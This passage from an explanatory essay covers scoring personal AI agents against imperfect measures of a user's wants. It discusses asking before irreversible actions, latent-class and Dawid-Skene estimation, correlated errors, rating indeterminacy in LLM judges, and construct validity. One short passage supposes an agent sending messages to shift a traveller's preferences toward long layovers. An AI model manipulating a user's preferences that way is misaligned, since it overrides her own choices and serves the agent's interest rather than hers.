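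The calculation also assumes that the agent's errors aren't concentrated in one kind of booking, as they were with the long layovers, and that her answers are always right. If 10% of her answers are wrong, the expected loss from asking is 1 + 0.10 × 8 = 1.8, and even the agent that is 80% faithful does better by acting without asking.

The case for letting an agent act alone is stronger when she can reverse the action. Suppose she can cancel a wrong booking within a day, which reduces the total loss from 8 to 2. At 80% fidelity, the expected loss falls to 0.20 × 2 = 0.4 if she catches every error in time. If she catches only one in ten, it is 0.20 × (0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 8) = 1.48, and the agent should still ask. She has to catch more than half of the errors for acting to have a lower expected loss than asking. A cancel button is therefore a good reason to let the agent act alone only if people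 use it, and most of Habermolt's users never revised anything.

For an action she can't reverse, such as sending a letter of resignation, the loss from a mistake might be 40. The expected loss is then 2 even at 95% fidelity, so the agent should ask unless its fidelity is above 97.5%. Her verdict afterwards may still be an excellent reference for scoring the agent, but it comes too late to help her. Fell's participants initially wanted an agent that would advise them and act only with their permission, although part of the appeal was having less energy admin. An agent that asked mainly about irreversible actions would spare them many of the questions.

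Changing someone's preferences is hard to reverse for a different reason. If the messages about airport lounges work, the traveller won't ask the agent to undo their effect, because by then she will like long stops. She would object only before her preferences change, so the agent has to ask her before it sends the first message.

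## Statistical methods for scoring without a gold standard

The traveller's choices, ratings and later verdicts can all be wrong, and an evaluator has no error-free record to check them against. But the evaluator can compare them with one another and, under certain assumptions, use their rates of agreement to work out how often each one is wrong.

### Working out accuracy from agreement

A *latent-class* model assumes that each question has a true answer that nobody observes, and that every measure reports it with some errors. Suppose an evaluator has 1,000 pairs of tickets and three measures of which ticket in each pair the traveller wants. These are her choice on a booking site, the ticket she gave more stars, and her brother's guess. Suppose also that each measure errs equally often whichever ticket she wants, and that its errors have nothing to do with the errors of the others. Two measures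 with accuracies p and q agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their agreement a is

a = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

which rearranges to

2a − 1 = (2p − 1)(2q − 1)

| Measures compared | Agreement (a) | 2a − 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Choices and ratings | 74% | 0.48 |
| Choices and brother's guesses | 70% | 0.40 |
| Ratings and brother's guesses | 65% | 0.30 |

Her choices appear in the first two rows. Multiplying those rows and dividing by the third cancels out the ratings and the guesses, so (2p − 1)² = 0.48 × 0.40 / 0.30 = 0.64 for her choices. That makes 2p − 1 equal to 0.8 and the accuracy of her choices 90%. The same steps give 80% for her ratings and 75% for her brother. (The formula for estimating reliability from three rounds of answers divides correlations in the same way.)

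The evaluator can now correct an agent's score. If the agent matches her choices 82% of the time and its errors are also independent, then 2a − 1 is 0.64. Dividing by 0.8 gives 0.8 again, so the agent picks the ticket she wants 90% of the time, eight points more than its raw score.

The square root of 0.64 could also be −0.8. Accuracies of 10%, 20% and 25% would produce exactly the same table, because reversing all three measures' answers doesn't change how often they agree. This is Armstrong and Mindermann's problem again, and to rule out these lower accuracies the evaluator needs the normative assumption that the measures do better than chance.

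The full method allows different error rates for different answers, since a brother may spot every short stop she would pay for and still miss half the cheap tickets she would accept. Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published it in 1979 and illustrated it with anaesthetists who had graded the same patients' fitness for surgery. The calculation starts with a provisional answer for each item, such as the majority vote, and estimates each rater's error rates as if those answers were true. It then revises the answers, giving more weight to raters who seem more accurate, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing.

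Siu Hui and Stephen Walter showed in 1980 that two measures can be enough if the evaluator applies them to two groups. They were estimating the error rates of medical tests when no test was perfect. In the travel case, the groups might be business travellers and students, who differ in how often they want the short stop. Each group supplies three independent frequencies, for a total of six. There are also six unknowns, which are the share of people in each group who want the short stop and two error rates for each measure. The method fails if the two shares are the same, because the second group then adds no information. It also assumes that each measure errs equally often in both groups, which would be false if business travellers hurried through the ratings.

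### When two measures make the same mistake

The assumption most likely to fail is that errors are independent. Suppose the traveller made her choices and gave her star ratings on the same web page, which showed prices in large type. Her choices are still right on 90% of the pairs and her ratings on 80%, but both are now wrong on 7% of the pairs instead of 2%. Their agreement therefore rises from 74% to 84%. Her brother never saw the page, so his agreement with her choices and with her ratings stays the same.

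| Measure | True accuracy | Estimate with independent errors | Estimate with the shared bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choices | 90% | 90% | 97.6% |
| Ratings | 80% | 80% | 85.7% |
| Brother's guesses | 75% | 75% | 71.0% |

The evaluator now thinks her choices are almost perfect, though they are no better than before. Her brother appears less accurate because he doesn't repeat the other measures' mistakes. When her choice and her rating favour one ticket and her brother favours the other, the model gives a 99% probability that he is wrong, but he is right in about one such case in five.

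A biased estimate can also reward the wrong agent. An agent that always booked the ticket with more stars would be right 80% of the time but match her choices 84% of the time. An evaluator who knew that her choices were 90% accurate, and assumed that her errors and the agent's were independent, would estimate the agent's accuracy at 92.5%.

Three agreement rates determine three accuracies exactly, which leaves no data for testing the assumptions. A fourth measure makes a test possible. Suppose the traveller's mother also guesses, with an accuracy of 70%, and let a be the rate at which two measures agree. If all errors are independent, multiplying 2a − 1 for choices and ratings by 2a − 1 for brother and mother should give the same result as multiplying 2a − 1 for choices and brother by 2a − 1 for ratings and mother. With the shared bias, the first product is 0.68 × 0.20 = 0.136 and the second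 is 0.40 × 0.24 = 0.096, so at least one assumption is wrong.

The mismatch has more than one possible cause. The web page may have misled the traveller twice, or her brother and mother may share an outdated idea of her as a student who could sleep anywhere. Both explanations fit all six agreement rates exactly, so the rates can't show which is right. Her choices are 90% accurate under the first explanation and 97.6% under the second. The evaluator has to know something about web pages or families to decide between them.

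Errors can also coincide without any shared source, because some questions are harder than others. People switch their answers mostly on close calls, so measures of their preferences probably fail together on those. Suppose three measures are always right on easy pairs and right 60% of the time on close ones, with equal numbers of each. Their average accuracy is 80%, but any two of them agree on 76% of pairs, from which the formula estimates an accuracy of 86%. Adding a fourth measure of the same type wouldn't reveal the error, because all the products would be equal, but separating the easy pairs from the close ones before doing the calculation would reveal it.

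### More than one acceptable answer

So far, we have assumed that every pair of tickets has one right answer. On some close calls, the traveller might be content with either ticket, and an evaluator who makes her pick one will record a preference she doesn't have.

Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) call this *rating indeterminacy* in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, the published version of their paper on gold labels. They study AI judges, but the problem is the same for any reference built from people's answers. They propose asking each person for a *response set*, meaning every answer she considers reasonable.

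Suppose people are asked whether a comment is toxic, and 30% accept only Yes, 30% accept only No, and 40% would accept either. A survey that forces one answer gives

share answering Yes = 30% + 40% × f

where f is the share of the undecided group who say Yes when they have to choose. If all of them say No, the survey reports 30% Yes, and if all of them say Yes, it reports 70%. Moving the Yes button or adding "if in doubt, answer No" to the instructions could shift the result a long way without changing anybody's opinion.

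Forced answers also can't be converted back into response sets. If 50% of people answer Yes, the group might be split into two firmly opposed halves, or everyone might accept both answers and pick one at random. A judge that answers Yes contradicts half the people in the first case and nobody in the second. Guerdan and colleagues prove that, even when nobody answers carelessly, forced choices reveal the response sets only if the task offers a separate option for every set that people might hold. In this example, adding the option "Either is reasonable" would be enough.

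#### How a better judge can lose

AI judges have to resolve the same ambiguity, and they may do so differently from people. Suppose that 30% of people accept only Yes as the answer to whether a comment is toxic, 30% accept only No, and 40% accept either. If three-quarters of those who accept either answer No, only 40% of people answer Yes and the majority label is No. A website that hides any comment at least half of people would accept calling toxic should hide this one, because 70% accept Yes. But when judges are scored against the majority label, a judge that answers Yes is marked wrong and one that answers No is marked right. If many comments are like this, the evaluator will choose the judge that leaves them up.

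When an evaluator already has a large set of forced answers, Guerdan and colleagues suggest asking some people both ways on a small sample of items. In this example, the sample would show that half of those who answered No would also accept Yes. Applying that rate to the remaining answers gives 40% + 0.5 × 60% = 70%, the right figure. They then score a judge by the squared difference between its acceptance rate and people's for each answer, so large misses count most.

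In experiments with 11 rating tasks and nine commercial language models, judges selected by validation against forced choices performed up to 31% worse than those selected with response sets. The first version of the paper, which used five models on a single set of online comments, reported 34%.

The comments came with only forced-choice answers, so the researchers had to assume how many people who answered "not toxic" or "hard to say" would also have accepted "toxic". The results depend heavily on that assumption. The table gives the share of comments on which each judge would agree with people about whether to hide the comment.

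| Assumed share who would also accept "toxic" | Judge chosen by majority label | Judge chosen by squared difference | Best judge available |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 61% | 6% | 61% |
| 20% | 68% | 52% | 68% |
| 30% | 55% | 79% | 84% |
| 40% | 42% | 96% | 100% |

Selecting by majority labels gave the best judge when the assumed share was 20% or lower, and a poor one when it was higher. Selecting by squared difference did the opposite, and at 0% it gave Mistral Small, which made the wrong decision on 94% of comments. Mistral Small was also the judge that scored 100% in the bottom row. Both results would make sense if it called nearly every comment toxic, because more comments count as toxic as the assumed share rises. These results support collecting response sets more strongly than they support any particular formula, because nobody knows which row of the table applies until people are asked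 which answers they would accept.

#### Careless answers in response sets

People can make mistakes in response sets too, for instance by overlooking a reasonable answer. Guerdan and colleagues distinguish the set a person gives from her *stable* response set, which she would endorse consistently if she were careful. In their simulations, these errors had less influence than forced choice on which judge an evaluator selected, even when people gave the wrong set 30% of the time. But the errors seriously distorted estimates of how many outputs were toxic.

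The first result is partly a consequence of how the simulation worked. The simulated judges differed from people at random, in ways unrelated to people's errors, so those errors gave no judge a systematic advantage. A real judge trained on careless ratings may copy the carelessness and benefit from it, as the star-following agent did. In the simulations, increasing the number of ratings per item from one to three improved the selection of judges more than correcting for forced choice did. With one rating per item, the decision to allow or hide an output differed from the whole population's decision on 30% of items.

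#### Limits on the score

An evaluator who can't collect response sets can still report a range. *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2024) considers whether "William is such a Cheesehead!" is derogatory. An American may read "Cheesehead" as a friendly word for a fan of the Green Bay Packers football team, while a Dutch reader may know it as a wartime insult. If both readings are reasonable, either answer is right, but scoring against a gold label counts one of them as an error.

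Suppose a system matches the gold labels on 70 of 100 items, and a check of a random sample suggests that 20 of the 100 have more than one right answer. If the gold labels are all acceptable answers, the system's true score is at least 70%. It is at most 90%, because all 20 items could be among its 30 misses. If the evaluator can identify the 20 items and finds that the system missed only 12 of them, the upper limit falls to 82%. If the questions are yes/no, both answers to those 20 items are acceptable, so the true score is exactly 82%.

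A personal agent needs a stricter standard than whether some reasonable person would accept its answer. The response set should be the traveller's own, because a booking that only a stranger would be happy with doesn't serve her. Bernheim and Rangel's rule left the three-hour and nineteen-hour stops unranked, but if she is content with both, she can say so directly by including them in her response set. However, someone who ticks every box to finish quickly also seems content with everything, and any agent will score 100% on that person's response set. Including a few tickets that nobody would accept, such as one costing $100 more for the same seat, would help identify these people.

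### Testing what a score measures

Psychologists faced a similar problem with traits such as anxiety, which also have no gold standard. In 1955 Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl proposed testing a measure by the predictions that follow from it and from a theory of the trait. For example, a theory might predict that anxious people behave differently from others before an exam, and a questionnaire gains support if the people it scores as anxious behave that way. When a prediction fails, the questionnaire or the theory may be wrong.

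In 1959 Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske added that a measure can be invalid because it correlates too strongly with measures of other traits. They advised researchers to measure at least two traits by at least two methods and compare the correlations. Suppose an evaluator uses both a survey and past bookings to estimate how much each of 200 travellers dislikes long stops and how much they dislike early departures. The table shows two possible results.

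| Correlation between | Survey works | Survey fails |
|---|---|---|
| Long stops by survey and long stops by bookings | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Long stops and early departures, both by survey | 0.25 | 0.65 |
| Long stops by survey and early departures by bookings | 0.10 | 0.10 |

When the survey works, its measure of a dislike correlates more strongly with another method's measure of the same dislike than with its own measure of a different one. If people who complain about one thing in the survey complain about everything, it mostly measures how much they complain. An evaluator who looked only at the survey would probably still trust it, because its four answers about long stops would agree closely with each other.

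Jacobs and Wallach brought these tests to computer systems. In *Position: Evaluating Generative AI Systems Is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* (2025), Hanna Wallach and colleagues argued that evaluators tend to go straight from a vague idea to a benchmark, and recommended writing a precise definition in between. For example, "the agent does what the traveller wants" is vague, but an evaluator can test "the agent books a ticket that the traveller would keep after reading the full itinerary." A traveller with no knowledge of statistics can also object that this definition ignores the price.

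With a definition in hand, an evaluator can predict how a sound fidelity score should behave.

| Test | Expected result for a sound score |
|---|---|
| Give the agent another traveller's profile | The score falls clearly |
| Remove half of what the agent knows about her | The score falls |
| Make the agent's messages warmer but keep the bookings | The score stays the same |
| Compare agents' scores with how often users cancel bookings they have inspected | Agents with higher scores have fewer cancellations |
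| Compare users' scores for one agent with how generously they rate restaurants | Little or no relationship |

The profile swap is easy to run and shows how much of an agent's score depends on knowing the particular user. If an agent scores 80% with the traveller's own profile and 76% with a stranger's, knowing about her adds only four percentage points. The other 76 come from choices that would suit most people or from the agent's default behaviour.

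Some correlations are harder to interpret. Scores will probably be higher for people with common tastes, which may be a fault in the score or a correct finding that the agent serves those people better. A correlation with the agent's general ability is also ambiguous, because an agent that can't read a timetable will also fail to find the flights a user wants. But if fidelity scores rank agents exactly as a timetable test does, they add nothing to that test's ranking.

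A score may also measure different things in different groups, which a retest can't detect. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend a method from educational testing called *differential item functioning*, which compares how people from different groups answer a question when they have the same overall level of a trait. Suppose Australians and Belgians dislike waiting equally according to ten other questions, but Australians are much less likely to say they mind "a long layover". Australians may take "long" to mean twelve hours and Belgians four. If so, the evaluator should replace "long" with a number of hours before comparing how well an agent serves each group. The method needs several questions about the same preference, and most datasets of AI feedback have only one.

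### Ranking agents without choosing a reference

After these tests, an evaluator may still have several defensible references. These are often enough to rank some of the agents.

| | Match with instructions | Match with past bookings | Match with later approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 90% | 70% | 80% |
| Agent B | 85% | 60% | 75% |
| Agent C | 95% | 55% | 70% |

Agent A beats Agent B on all three references, so A is the better agent whichever reference is right. Any weighted average of the three would also put A ahead of B. A and C can't be ranked this way, because C follows instructions better but does worse on the other two. The evaluator can still report that C comes out ahead only if instructions get more than two-thirds of the total weight. A reader who thinks no reference deserves that much can pick A without settling the exact weights.

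The two Alpaca versions, one built on ratings and one on rankings, fit this pattern. Both beat plain Alpaca whether judged by ratings or by rankings, but neither beat the other under both methods. Bernheim and Rangel's rule for inconsistent choices follows the same logic.

If the evaluator adds a near-copy of an existing record, an average shifts towards that record, but the result of requiring an agent to win on every reference stays the same. However, one bad reference can block a ranking. For example, if users gave five-star ratings in reply to a message that hid the layover, those ratings might favour Agent B, and Agent A would no longer win on every reference. The evaluator therefore needs a reason to include each reference, beyond its being in the database.

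An agent can also lead on every reference by luck. If two agents are equally good and the results on three references are independent, one or the other will lead on all three about a quarter of the time. In practice this happens more often, because the references usually cover the same bookings and partly agree. The evaluator should check that each lead is larger than chance would explain.

Even when one agent truly scores higher than another against every reference, the result can mislead if different references are right on different trips. Suppose an evaluator compares two agents choosing between two tickets on each of ten trips. The traveller's instruction and her past bookings favour the same ticket on six trips, and that ticket is the one she wants. On the other four they conflict, and the instruction is right on two and the bookings on two.

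| Trips matched | Agent D | Agent E |
|---|---|---|
| Six trips where the records agree | 6 | 5 |
| Two trips where only the instruction is right | 0 | 2 |
| Two trips where only the past bookings are right | 0 | 2 |
| Total match with instruction | 8 | 7 |
| Total match with past bookings | 8 | 7 |
| Total match with what she wants | 6 | 9 |

Agent D scores higher on both references but serves her much worse, because each time the references conflict it follows the wrong one and still gets credit for a match. Winning on both references shows that D is better only if the same reference is right on every trip, or if which one is right varies in a way unrelated to what the agents do. A more cautious evaluator would count correct bookings on the six trips where the references agree and report a range for the others. D then has between 6 and 10 correct bookings and E between 5 and 9, and because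 these ranges overlap, the evaluator can't tell which agent is better.

How an evaluator measures agreement can matter as much as the choice of reference. Guerdan and colleagues prove that two measures of agreement will rank a pair of judges differently for some set of human ratings, unless one measure always rises when the other does. Their proof puts all the weight on a single item, so it shows that such reversals are possible, but not that they are common. An evaluator can check for a reversal by calculating the ranking under each measure.

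### What the measures have in common

All these methods compare imperfect measures with one another. A critic can object that they find only what the measures share, which may not be what the person wants.

The twenty trips on which an agent always bought the cheapest ticket show how serious this can be. Suppose the traveller wanted the shorter trip on the eight with long layovers and the cheapest ticket on the other twelve. An evaluator has three measures of what she wants, and can collect them on many similar trips: her instruction, her choices on a page that hides layovers, and her same-day ratings. Each measure points to the cheapest ticket 90% of the time and departs from it independently of the others. Any two therefore agree 82% of the time, and the latent-class formula gives each an accuracy of 90%. In fact, each points to the ticket she wants only 58% of the time. The agent matches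 each measure 90% of the time, which the formula converts into a score of 100%, although its true score is 60%.

Adding a good measure doesn't help. Suppose the evaluator also records her approval a week later, which reflects what she wants 90% of the time. It agrees with each of the other measures only 56% of the time, so the formula puts its accuracy at 58% and the only good measure looks like the worst. The check with a fourth measure also passes perfectly, because the errors are independent around a shared answer, "the cheapest ticket". The agreement rates don't show that this isn't what she wants.

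So the critic is right about agreement rates. The want shows in the person's later approval, but the method goes wrong because the other three measures outweigh that approval. One reply to the critic is that a want with no effect on anything a person says or does would be of no use to her or to an agent. That may be true, but it doesn't apply to this want.

It is better to choose measures that would fail for different reasons. Campbell and Fiske wanted their methods to be as different as possible because two similar questionnaires will share faults. Her instruction, page choices and ratings all leave out the layover, so together they are little better as evidence than one of them alone. Her later approval, a filter she set in advance and her brother's guess have less in common. They could still all be wrong, but their agreement is less likely to be due to one missing fact.

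The evaluator can also run an experiment, showing the layover in large type to half of a group of similar travellers and hiding it from the other half, to see whether it affects their choices. If it does, the choices made without it aren't a good guide to what people want when they know about it. This conclusion assumes that choices made with more relevant information deserve more weight. Most people would accept that for a nineteen-hour stop, but they may disagree about whether a photograph of someone asleep on an airport bench informs travellers or frightens them.

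These methods can't recover one consistent preference from someone who doesn't have one. If the traveller wants the cheap ticket on one page and the short trip on another, a latent-class model will still assign a true answer to each pair of tickets and treat her other answers as errors. The evaluator would do better to fit the model separately for each page and see whether the inferred answers change.

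The records also show on which trips the measures disagree. Her later approval departs from the cheapest ticket on 10% of trips with ordinary stops and 90% of trips with long ones. If it were simply noisy, with an accuracy of 58%, it would depart from the cheapest ticket about equally often on every kind of trip. Before giving her later approval less weight, the evaluator should look at the trips where it disagrees with the other measures and ask what those trips have in common.
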